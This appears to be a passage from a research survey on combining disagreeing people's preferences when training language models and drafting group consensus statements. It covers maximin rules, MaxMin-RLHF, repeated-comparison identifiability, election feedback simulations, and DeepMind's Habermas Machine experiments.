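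The version of the median they used wasn't fully strategyproof. The three medians may not add up to the whole budget, so the rule scales them up or down. In one of their examples, five voters have a budget of 100, and the medians of their honest proposals are 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scales up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A voter who wants 20, 20 and 60 can get exactly that by proposing 35, 35 and 30, which changes the medians to 10, 10 and 30. Some participants in the laboratory had similar opportunities, but none managed to exploit them. So people exaggerate when the way to do it is obvious, but may miss more complicated strategies.

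Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested whether people behave differently when they know they are training an AI system. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Washington University in St. Louis reports that in five experiments, each with about 200 to 300 people, those who thought they were training an AI insisted on a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their choices no longer trained the AI.

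This shows that people may change their answers when they know an AI will learn from them, but not that they do so strategically. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and Kool suggested that people might simply have followed their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

In actual rating data, inconsistency is much better documented than strategic misreporting. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the inconsistency mainly to raters who have no settled opinion, and a strategyproof rule doesn't correct for that. Wojtowicz and colleagues say misreporting isn't a major issue for today's chatbots. They expect it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions and the people affected compete openly over how those systems should behave.

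## Protecting the rater farthest from the result

The median, the mean and the win count can all leave one rater far from the result if enough of the others are close to it. A developer who finds this unacceptable could instead use a maximin rule, which picks the result that makes the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible. The low-quantile scores in distributional preference learning roughly approximate this rule.

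If all raters mind distance equally, the best position under a maximin rule is the midpoint of the extremes, which is 0.35 for the five raters. Of the three available responses, the rule picks the one at 0.5. The number of raters at each position makes no difference, so the result would be the same with 300 raters at 0.1 and two at 0.6.

### How far one outlier moves the target

*Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback* uses four voters at 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 to show how far the midpoint can be from the median.

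| Position | Largest distance | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (midpoint of extremes) | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.675 (mean) | 0.675 | 1.35 |
| 0.85 (median) | 0.85 | 1.1 |

Moving the result from the median to the midpoint brings it 0.35 closer to the voter at 0 but increases the other three voters' combined distance from it by 0.95. Whether this is fair depends on how much worse it is to be very far from the result than moderately far. Under a maximin rule, the most extreme case, no gain to the other three can make up for any loss to the worst-off voter.

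The midpoint is at 0.5 only because one voter is at 0. If that voter were at 0.7, the midpoint would rise to 0.85 and the median would stay the same. When the most extreme rater moves, the midpoint moves half as far, however many other raters there are. In a group of 1,000, the mean would move only a thousandth as far. On a scale with no natural end, such as formality, a single voter at −3 would move the midpoint to −1, far from what the other three want.

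That extreme rater might have a serious need that nobody else shares, but might also have misread the instructions or be lying. If one of the two raters at 0.6 falsely claims an ideal point of 1, the midpoint rises from 0.35 to 0.55, close to the 0.6 that rater actually wants. The same lie would raise the mean only from 0.3 to 0.38.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced a maximin rule for training language models. It protects groups of raters instead of individuals. They begin with what happens to a minority when developers fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. If rewards are weighted sums of features, they prove that for a sufficiently distinct group

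distance between the shared weights and the group's own weights ≥ ε(1 − s) / (4D)

where s is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. With two groups, a group that supplies 10% of the data has a lower limit nine times as high as the group that supplies 90%.

Their method gives each group its own reward model. Developers don't need to know the groups in advance, because an expectation-maximization algorithm infers them from the raters' choices:

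1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model. At each step, find the group with the lowest average reward under the current model, and update the model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

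The number of groups controls how much an outlier matters. With one group, the method is ordinary RLHF. With as many groups as raters, it protects every rater, including careless ones. In between, an eccentric rater has little influence if the algorithm puts them in a large group, but counts as much as everyone else combined if it gives them a separate group.

Because the method compares average rewards, it can favour a mixture of answers over a compromise. Suppose the five raters form two groups, with ideal points at 0.1 and 0.6, and reward is minus the distance from the ideal point, ignoring the penalty. If the model always answers at 0.5, the raters at 0.1 are 0.4 away. If it answers at 0 in 37.5% of cases and at 0.5 in the rest, both groups are 0.29 away on average. The mixture is better for the worst-off group, but in 37.5% of cases the raters at 0.6 get an answer that is 0.6 away, so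 the better average may not help someone who asks only one question.

### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Standard RLHF made the reviews positive but long, while the maximin method made them both positive and short. This was an easy case because a review can be both. The aims would conflict if some raters wanted few warnings in an answer and others wanted many.

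The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and pairs of rater groups that wanted opposite things. GPT-4 played all the raters, following one-line instructions. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that a primary-school child could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The second pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly and unfriendly ones. Each group had 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing. The algorithm sorted all of them into the right groups after four rounds.

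To see how standard RLHF treats minorities, the researchers changed the ratio of the groups, making group A the majority. They then had GPT-4 use each group's preferences to compare each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The win rates below are averages of their results for the three pairs of groups, and the accuracy figures cover only the first pair.

| Training | Reward model accuracy, group A | Reward model accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
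|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Standard, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Standard, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Standard, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2:1, the standard reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss. At 10:1, standard training left the minority worse off than the original model did. These results are good evidence that using a single reward model can serve the majority at the expense of a minority with opposing wishes.

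The evidence that the maximin method does better is weaker. Its users appear to have been split evenly between the groups, so the fair comparison is with standard training at 1:1. In that comparison, the maximin method's win rate is about 4 points higher for group B and about 1 point higher for group A, but with 50 prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by 7 points. The 12-point gap between the maximin method and standard training at 10:1 reflects both the rule and the more balanced data. A test of whether the method protects a small minority would train both methods on the same lopsided data, as the GPT-2 experiment did.

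The groups were also unusually easy to find because every user followed one of two opposite instructions and the researchers set the algorithm to find two groups. Real raters may differ in many ways at once and give inconsistent answers, so the algorithm could sort them into groups they wouldn't recognize.

Later work has looked for ways to reach similar goals with less computation. *MPO* (2025) shows that the maximin method corresponds to training on a weighted sum of several rewards, using the least favourable weights. In the five-rater illustration, those weights are 62.5% for the group at 0.1 and 37.5% for the group at 0.6, which makes the responses at 0 and 0.5 tie. *MPO* describes practical limitations of both methods and proposes a way to mix preferences after training.

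Halpern and colleagues fit a small set of reward functions whose combined votes reproduce the observed split on each pair, without sorting raters into groups. Developers can then, for example, sample from the models this set produces or match each user with the most suitable one. But many sets can reproduce the same splits, and who counts as worst off may depend on which set is used.

### What one comparison per rater leaves open

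MaxMin-RLHF depends on knowing which comparisons came from the same rater. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping this information. One rater who judged 500 pairs then looks the same in the data as 500 raters who judged one pair each.

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B once each, and 50 choose each response. The data can't show whether the raters are all indifferent, in which case either response is fine, or firmly split, in which case either response will leave 50 people unhappy.

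Ge and colleagues prove that this problem can affect every comparison at once. In their model, a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and half of the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, so raters split evenly on every pair of responses. One such population might disagree only about formality, and another only about length. A very formal answer would be terrible for half of the first population and harmless to everyone in the second. A maximin rule should therefore avoid very formal answers for the first population and very long ones for the second. But because both populations split 50–50 on every pair, no method can tell which answers to avoid from single anonymous comparisons, however many raters take part.

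Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show a similar limit for raters who choose with some randomness, and argue for having raters judge three responses instead of two.

### What a second comparison adds

The simplest way to distinguish indifference from a lasting split is to ask the same rater about the same pair twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* gives a formula for this. Record each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B. Lasting disagreement, τ, is then

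τ = average of (first answer × second answer) − (average answer)²

In the example, if all 100 raters choose at random, each rater's two answers match half the time, so the first term is 0 and τ is 0. If the raters are firmly split, each rater's answers always match, so τ is 1. A more intuitive way to calculate τ is to subtract how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer from how often two different raters disagree, then double the result.

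This assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. An indifferent rater who repeats an earlier answer to seem consistent would appear to have a firm view.

Repeating the question still can't distinguish a rater who finds both responses equally good from one whose slight preference changes from moment to moment. Developers need to offer an option such as "no preference" to tell them apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* tested these ideas on simulated data, where the correct action was, depending on the case, to treat disagreement as noise, personalize the answers, or ask for more information. A decision rule did little better than chance with single forced choices. It identified all three cases reliably only when it had both repeated answers and a "no preference" option.

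Asking each rater about two different pairs can reveal even more. Ge and colleagues describe a comparison by the difference q between the two responses' features, so a rater with weights θ picks the first response when θ·q is positive. Developers choose q in random directions. Let Q(q) be the share of raters who pick the first response, and Q(q, q′) the share who do so for both of two pairs. Then

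average of Q(q) × q = c × (average θ)

average of Q(q, q′) × qᵢ × q′ⱼ = c² × (average of θᵢθⱼ)

where c is a known constant and i and j are any two features. The first equation recovers the average rater from one answer each. The second also recovers how the raters' weights spread out around that average. In the population that disagrees about formality, a rater who picks the more formal response in one pair will pick it in another, and this shows up as a correlation between the answers.

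Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per rater are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights, given enough raters. One answer is enough if each rater says whether they strongly prefer the first response, for nearly any definition of "strongly". Developers can use the distribution to score a response by its average utility minus a penalty for how much its utility varies among raters, or to choose a set of responses so that most raters like at least one of them.

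These results rest on strong assumptions. Utility must be a weighted sum of known features, developers must be able to produce pairs that differ in any direction, and all raters' weight vectors must have the same length, so that nobody cares more overall than anyone else. This last assumption is why developers can learn average utility from one comparison per rater here, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proved is impossible in general.

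Without such assumptions, even many repetitions may not be enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeated comparisons, two populations can give exactly the same pattern of answers but differ in which response has the higher average utility. The populations below show this for two repetitions, with raters who choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

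| Population | Raters | How often they pick A | Utility of A minus utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | +2.2 |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | −0.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | −2.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | +0.4 |

In both populations, A wins half of the comparisons, and 29% of raters pick A twice. But average utility is higher for A in the first population and for B in the second. A developer who wants to avoid large losses should make the same choices, because the other option would leave a fifth of the raters 2.2 units worse off. A third repetition would distinguish these two populations, but other pairs would still look the same.

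We also can't tell from comparisons how satisfied a rater is in absolute terms. If we add 10 to the value of every response for one rater, that rater's choices stay the same, but the rater is much less likely to count as the worst off. With the midpoint rule, we avoid this problem by assuming that all raters would be equally happy at their own ideal points. MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' fitted rewards directly, so it can identify the worst-off group only if the reward models share a meaningful zero point and scale, and the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't provide a shared zero point.

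### Repeated elections

All of these rules treat people's ideal points as fixed. But people who live with a result may change their views, which would make the next result depend on the last one. *Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback* simulates this for elections. After each election, voters move part of the way toward the winner's position, and candidates can move toward the average position of their supporters.

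Mukherjee compares election rules by two distances. The winner radius, R, which a maximin rule tries to minimize, is the distance from the winner to the farthest voter. The supporter gap, S, is the largest distance between any candidate and the average position of that candidate's supporters.

Let D be voter disagreement, measured as the variance of their positions. If every voter moves the same fraction of the way to the winner, D shrinks by the same proportion whoever wins, so the election rule has no effect on it. The rule can matter only if that fraction depends on a voter's distance from the winner. Mukherjee proves that in this case

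expected D after the election ≤ q² × D before + noise, where q = 1 − a + L × R

Here a is a lower limit on the fraction that any voter moves, and L limits how quickly that fraction changes with distance. A smaller winner radius gives a smaller q and so a stronger guarantee that disagreement will shrink. If q stays below 1, disagreement eventually settles at or below noise/(1 − q²).

A stronger guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a better result, as the four voters at 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 illustrate. Suppose there is no noise. If a voter at distance d from the winner moves a fraction 0.2 + 0.1d of the way to it, distant voters move proportionally more. If the fraction is 0.3 − 0.1d, they move proportionally less. The bound is the same in both cases.

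| Winner | Guaranteed fall in disagreement | Actual fall if distant voters move more | Actual fall if distant voters move less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.85 | 22% | 48% | 39% |
| Midpoint, 0.5 | 28% | 43% | 44% |

The midpoint always has the better guarantee, but it reduces disagreement more than the median does only if distant voters respond less. When they respond more, a winner at the median pulls the outlier strongly toward the other three. In the theory, Mukherjee assumes that distant voters respond more, but also notes that the theorem compares upper limits and doesn't predict which rule will do better.

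A similar bound applies to disagreement among candidates, with the supporter gap in place of the winner radius. This bound doesn't cover plurality, because a candidate who moves slightly can gain or lose a whole block of voters at once.

### The trade-off in the simulations

The main study consists of 1,134 simulations, each with 900 voters on a two-dimensional map and 20 rounds of elections. Mukherjee varied the voters' starting positions, the relative size of the camps, the candidates, and how voters and candidates respond. In some versions, voters far from the winner react with a backlash.

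The abstract mentions seven standard rules and one benchmark, but the main study compares five standard rules (plurality, instant runoff, approval voting, score voting and a Condorcet method) and two versions of the benchmark. The benchmark, called Fractional, adopts a weighted average of the candidates' positions instead of electing a candidate. Candidates with more voters nearby get more weight. One version spreads each voter's support more widely than the other.

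Mukherjee gives figures for one representative run after ten rounds:

| Rule | Winner radius | Supporter gap | Change in voter disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.894 | 0.069 | −0.002 |
| Score voting | 0.540 | 0.272 | −0.038 |
| Condorcet method | 0.533 | 0.088 | −0.038 |
| Fractional, narrow support | 0.516 | 0.186 | −0.038 |
| Fractional, wide support | 0.517 | 0.270 | −0.038 |

Plurality kept candidates close to their supporters but left some voters very far from the winner, and voter disagreement hardly changed. The Fractional rules had the smallest winner radius but larger supporter gaps. When each voter's support is spread over several candidates, every candidate's supporters come from across the map, so the supporters' average position moves toward the centre and away from the candidate.

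Mukherjee concludes that rules generally have to trade one distance against the other. This pattern holds across the simulations as a whole, but with exceptions. In this run, the Condorcet method had nearly as small a winner radius as the Fractional rules and nearly as small a supporter gap as plurality. The four rules other than plurality also reduced voter disagreement by the same amount, despite their different winner radii.

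A separate experiment tested the maximin idea more directly, without limiting the winner to the candidates' positions. It simulated 1,400 voters, 70% of them in one camp. In each of 16 rounds, one procedure chose the position with the smallest winner radius, and another chose the position that would most reduce voter disagreement in the next round. By the end, the second procedure had reduced disagreement more. The winner radius grew under both procedures because the simulation included a voter backlash that gradually spread the electorate out.

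Choosing the winner that was as close as possible to the farthest voter mostly changed the majority camp's views, while choosing the winner to reduce disagreement mostly changed the minority camp's. A rule that protects the farthest voter may therefore change the majority's views over time, as well as give the minority a better result in each round.

### From elections to retrained models

Developers who repeatedly retrain a model on its users' judgments could create a similar loop, in which the model's answers influence the judgments it is next trained on. But Mukherjee's results are about elections, and the voter bound would apply to a model only if several conditions held.

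In every round, each user would have to move at least some minimum fraction of the way toward the model's position. Users who ignored the model or reacted against it would break this condition. The bound also requires that the fraction change gradually with distance. The four-voter example suggests that developers would need to know whether the fraction rises or falls with distance before choosing between a median and a maximin rule.

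All users would also have to respond to the same position. A chatbot that adapts to each user has no single winner and could pull people toward many different positions. The same people would also have to keep supplying judgments. If the two raters at 0.6 stopped using a model that always answered at 0, disagreement among the remaining raters would fall to zero even though nobody had changed their mind.

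The supporter gap has no obvious counterpart when there is only one model. It might apply to several companies whose models compete for users, if each company trained its model on its own customers' judgments.

The simulations include no people or language models, so they don't test these conditions. Two studies discussed earlier address parts of the loop. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues suggests that a system that learns from people's behaviour can affect their attitudes, but it measured feelings about opponents after one set of tweets, not movement toward a shared position over many rounds. Treiman and colleagues found a lasting change in people's behaviour, but it came from knowing that an AI would learn from them, not from anything the AI had told them.

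## Consensus statements written for groups that disagree

Most of the training experiments described so far used simulated raters. DeepMind researchers instead worked with groups of real people who disagreed about political questions. A language model drafted statements on behalf of each group, and an explicit rule chose which draft the group received. Because each group had only a handful of people, the researchers could ask every member whether they accepted the chosen statement.

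### Predicting each person's agreement

The first of these studies, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into 746 groups. Its questions were about public policy, such as whether to lower speed limits or renationalise the railways. The researchers wrote 152 questions, had a language model produce thousands more, and kept 2,922 after removing any that seemed likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers.

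The members of each group, usually four or five people, privately wrote short opinions. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, was given the opinions and generated 16 candidate statements. A reward model then used each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate. A formula called a welfare function combined the members' predicted scores and picked the best candidate. Members rated the results on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

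Bakker and colleagues fitted this reward model to pairs of statements, much as in standard RLHF, but it also takes the person's own opinion as an input. The model therefore has much of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, and it can score the same statement differently for people who disagree. The researchers combine these scores afterwards, using a formula they can see and change.

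### From the average member to the worst-off

The welfare functions belong to one family. If u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted scores, the group's score is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much the formula favours members with low scores. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average. At α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks statements by the product of the scores. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts, which is a maximin rule.

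To see what theory predicts, suppose each of the five raters gets a utility of 1 minus the distance to their ideal point.

| Welfare function | Best position on the line | Best of the responses at 0, 0.5 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score (α = ∞) | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Changing the rule for combining raters' judgments moves the best position from the median to the midpoint of the extremes, but if only three responses are available, the same one wins under each rule.

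Bakker and colleagues also found that the choice of function made no reliable difference. When groups rated statements chosen by each of the three functions, no function did better than the others by its own standard. The only clear difference was that statements chosen for the highest average satisfied the least satisfied member better than statements chosen to help that member.

They suggest that choosing by average already raised the lowest ratings, so the other functions could add little. The candidates may also have been too alike, since one model wrote all 16 from the same opinions. As with MaxMin-RLHF, the maximin rule may have misidentified the worst-off person, because scores fitted to pairwise comparisons have no shared zero point.

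Using some selection rule did help. In a test with 224 people, the selected statements won roughly 60% of comparisons against statements from a fine-tuned model that skipped the selection step. They won about 80% against Chinchilla prompted with examples and 82% against Chinchilla prompted without examples. In another test, participants preferred the best selected statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time.

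On questions that divided a group, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds. The figure was 31.9% without selection among drafts, and 33.8% for Chinchilla prompted without examples. Much of the unanimity therefore came from having a model write a reasonable statement, regardless of the rule used to choose among drafts.

The researchers also secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some statements. The people they left out rated those statements 0.47 points lower for agreement than the people they included, but about the same for quality. So the statements depended on whose opinions went in, but half a point is a modest difference on a seven-point scale, which suggests that much of a statement's appeal wasn't specific to the group.

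### A simulated election

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, replaced the welfare function with a voting rule, the Schulze method. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Chinchilla again drafts 16 statements, and a smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system then uses the Schulze method to combine the predicted rankings.

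Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain why they gave up welfare functions in a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Adding up scores assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, and it may reward people who overstate their feelings. A ranking needs only comparisons within each person's own preferences, so the missing zero point no longer matters.

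*Split Cycle* (2020) defines the Schulze method in terms of the majority margin between each pair of statements. A path from x to y is a chain of statements in which each beats the next by a majority, and its strength is the smallest margin along it. Statement x defeats y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x. A statement wins if no other statement defeats it.

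Suppose nine people rank three statements. Four rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

| Pair | Strongest path forward | Strongest path back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B, strength 5 | B→C→A, strength 1 | A defeats B |
| A and C | A→B→C, strength 3 | C→A, strength 1 | A defeats C |
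| B and C | B→C, strength 3 | C→A→B, strength 1 | B defeats C |

A wins, although five of the nine people prefer C to it. In this case the method in effect overrules the narrowest majority.

*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that when there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Schulze winner. For the five raters, the Schulze method therefore picks the response at 0, whereas all three welfare functions pick 0.5. In theory, when members and candidates lie on a line, the Habermas Machine should choose the candidate nearest to the median member.

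*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves that the method is also independent of clones, so adding near-copies of a statement can't split its support. This matters when one language model writes all the candidates. The guarantee only covers copies that every voter ranks next to each other, so it doesn't cover a rewording that some members like much better than others do. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the researchers also chose the method for its robustness to strategic voting. That robustness can't be complete, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

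### How the groups responded

The experiments involved 5,734 UK participants in total. Each group saw several statements produced in this way. Members ranked them, and a second Schulze count, this time of real rankings, determined the winner. Members then wrote private critiques of the winning statement. The system used these critiques and the original opinions to produce revised statements, which the members ranked again.

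Across three cohorts, participants preferred the revised winner to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a statement just because they have worked on it longer, so Tessler and colleagues gave another 50 groups revised statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

A separate experiment compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups. The mediator in each group was a randomly chosen participant who was told how to write a group statement and promised a bonus if the group preferred it. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine had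 a critique round. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view and no less polarizing.

The researchers measured division by the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position, such as "taxes are too high", and the share who disagreed. A larger gap means less division: a four-to-one split gives 60 points and an even split gives zero. The gap grew by about 8 points on average during deliberation. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The gap didn't change among 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views can't explain the result. Human mediators may produce the same effect, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement.

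The follow-up attributes most of the groups' endorsement of the statements to the simulated election. This supports predicting members' preferences and selecting among drafts, but not the Schulze method in particular, because none of the seven evaluation experiments compared it with another rule.

### Measuring where a statement lies

Tessler and colleagues also measured the position of each statement. For every question, they wrote a "yes" answer and a "no" answer and converted both into embeddings of 768 numbers using Sentence-T5, a text encoder. The line between the two embeddings is the position axis. If a is the embedding of the "yes" answer, n that of the "no" answer and v that of any other text, its position can be written as

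(v − n)·(a − n) / |a − n|²

which is 0 for the "no" answer and 1 for the "yes" answer. The researchers then modelled each group statement's position as a weighted average of the positions of the members' opinions, and added up the weights on members in the minority.

The median member of a divided group belongs to the majority, so a statement at the median would give the minority a weight of about zero. A statement at the mean would give the minority a weight equal to its share of the group, which averaged 29%. The last column below shows where each weight would put a statement if 29% of a group were at 0.6 and the rest at 0.1.

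| Location | Weight on the minority | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.245 |
| Initial statements, as measured | 0.29 | 0.245 |
| Revised statements, as measured | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Midpoint of the two camps | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The initial statements were therefore at the mean on average. The critiques moved the revised statements toward the minority, about a third of the way from the mean to the midpoint. Spatial theory instead predicts that a Schulze election will select the median.

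The difference could come from the drafts. An election can pick only from the 16 statements Chinchilla writes, and if they all blend the group's opinions, even the one nearest to the median will include some of the minority's views. Members of the majority may also prefer statements that acknowledge the other side, in which case their preferences don't depend only on distance along the line.

The measurement is also rough, since the positions of participants' opinions on the axis accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed. The average weight of 0.29 could also come from a mix of statements, some favoring the majority and others the minority. Such a mix seems unlikely to fully explain the average, because the statements' positions became more concentrated between the two sides with each round.

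A more serious problem is that a text can land in the middle of the axis without taking a middle position. For example, "Most of us oppose the tax, but some of us think it would save lives" contains words from both sides but proposes no compromise. A statement that changes the subject might also land there. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that 96% of group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas that no combination of the original opinions would capture.

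### Compromise or common ground

In one example from Bakker and colleagues, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban, though two of them were worried about children, and the fourth wanted smoking banned everywhere. The full system's statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home. The fine-tuned model without selection proposed a ban in homes with children.

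| Participant | Rating of "ban in public places, not in the home" | Rating of "ban in homes with children" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (against a home ban) | 5 | 4 |
| 2 (against a home ban) | 7 | 6 |
| 3 (for a ban everywhere) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 (against a home ban) | 7 | 4 |

The ban in homes with children is a compromise on the disputed question, but everyone rated it lower than the winning statement, even participant 3, although it is closer to a complete ban. The winning statement combines the majority's position on the question with a point about public places, on which people could agree more easily. It wins under every welfare function in the family because every member rated it higher.

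The LessWrong explainer describes a similar case from the Habermas Machine experiments. Five people discussed compulsory voting, and the winning statement was mostly against it. It also proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea none of the five had mentioned. Four ended up opposed to fines for not voting, and the fifth still disagreed.

Both statements take a position at or near the median on the disputed question and add common ground from outside it. The spatial model can represent that common ground only with a second dimension, on which the members' ideal points are close together. But in another of Bakker and colleagues' examples, about subsidising house prices, the selected statement repeated one supporter's opinion almost word for word and left out the view of the member who opposed any subsidy. Three examples are too few to show how common each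 pattern is.

### Vague wording

A statement might also win wide support by being vague. If a group reads that wages should be fair, each member can take "fair" to mean their own ideal wage, so the statement seems close to everyone's view. For this reason, *Agora* (2026), a system that teaches people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements".

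Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this explanation on the Habermas Machine's own data. They had one language model invent specific cases for each topic and another play 30 people with different viewpoints, who judged whether each statement permitted each case. If x is the average judgment, from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the ambiguity for that case is

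4x(1 − x)

This value is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when they are evenly split. A statement's ambiguity is the average of this value over all cases.

Among initially divided groups, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' agreement without persuading opponents. In four public discussions on the online platform Pol.is, Dong and colleagues likewise found no consistent tendency for ambiguous statements to attract support from both opinion groups.

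These results are evidence against vagueness as the reason for the statements' success, though the simulated judges' ambiguity scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with real people's scores on the one topic where the researchers compared them. The scores are also relative, so they can show that the machine's vaguer statements did no better than its clearer ones, but not whether its statements were vague overall.

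### Endorsing a statement without changing one's mind

People can endorse a statement as a fair record of the discussion while keeping their own view. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of rounds and a move toward the group's opinion in 30.1%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final statement expressed their current perspective better than the opinion they had written. Tessler and colleagues accept that some endorsement may reflect what they call "settled disagreement", but argue that a shared account of a dispute is still useful for later decisions.

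Although the critiques moved the text toward the minority, participants who changed their minds moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

How much opinions shifted also depended on the question. In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Their views shifted in a common direction on five of the questions, though only weakly on three of those. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers had screened out the most inflammatory questions beforehand, so the results may not apply to the disputes where agreement is hardest to reach.

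*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe to the goal itself, that Habermas never thought deliberation should be steered toward consensus. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg question participants' trust in the system in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, participants may have trusted it because they thought it was objective and misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so such trust could have raised their ratings.

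### Who writes the candidates

A voting rule, even a fair one, can choose only among the statements it is given. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine therefore lets the language model control the agenda. If the model wrote only the responses at 0.5 and 0.8 for the five raters, all five would favor 0.5 and the Schulze method would pick it, but the vote would not reveal that three of them preferred 0. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues confirm that the system had no special mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse or representative, and they recommend that the candidates reflect the group's opinions proportionally.

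Other systems may not represent minority views as well as the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models tend to under-represent minority positions when they summarise large public discussions.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes an alternative to a single text called generative social choice, which produces several statements that together represent a group's range of views. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) instructs the language model to take "a single, clear stance" in each statement and forbids it to list several viewpoints. Statements written this way would be easier to place on an axis.

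### Larger groups and later experiments

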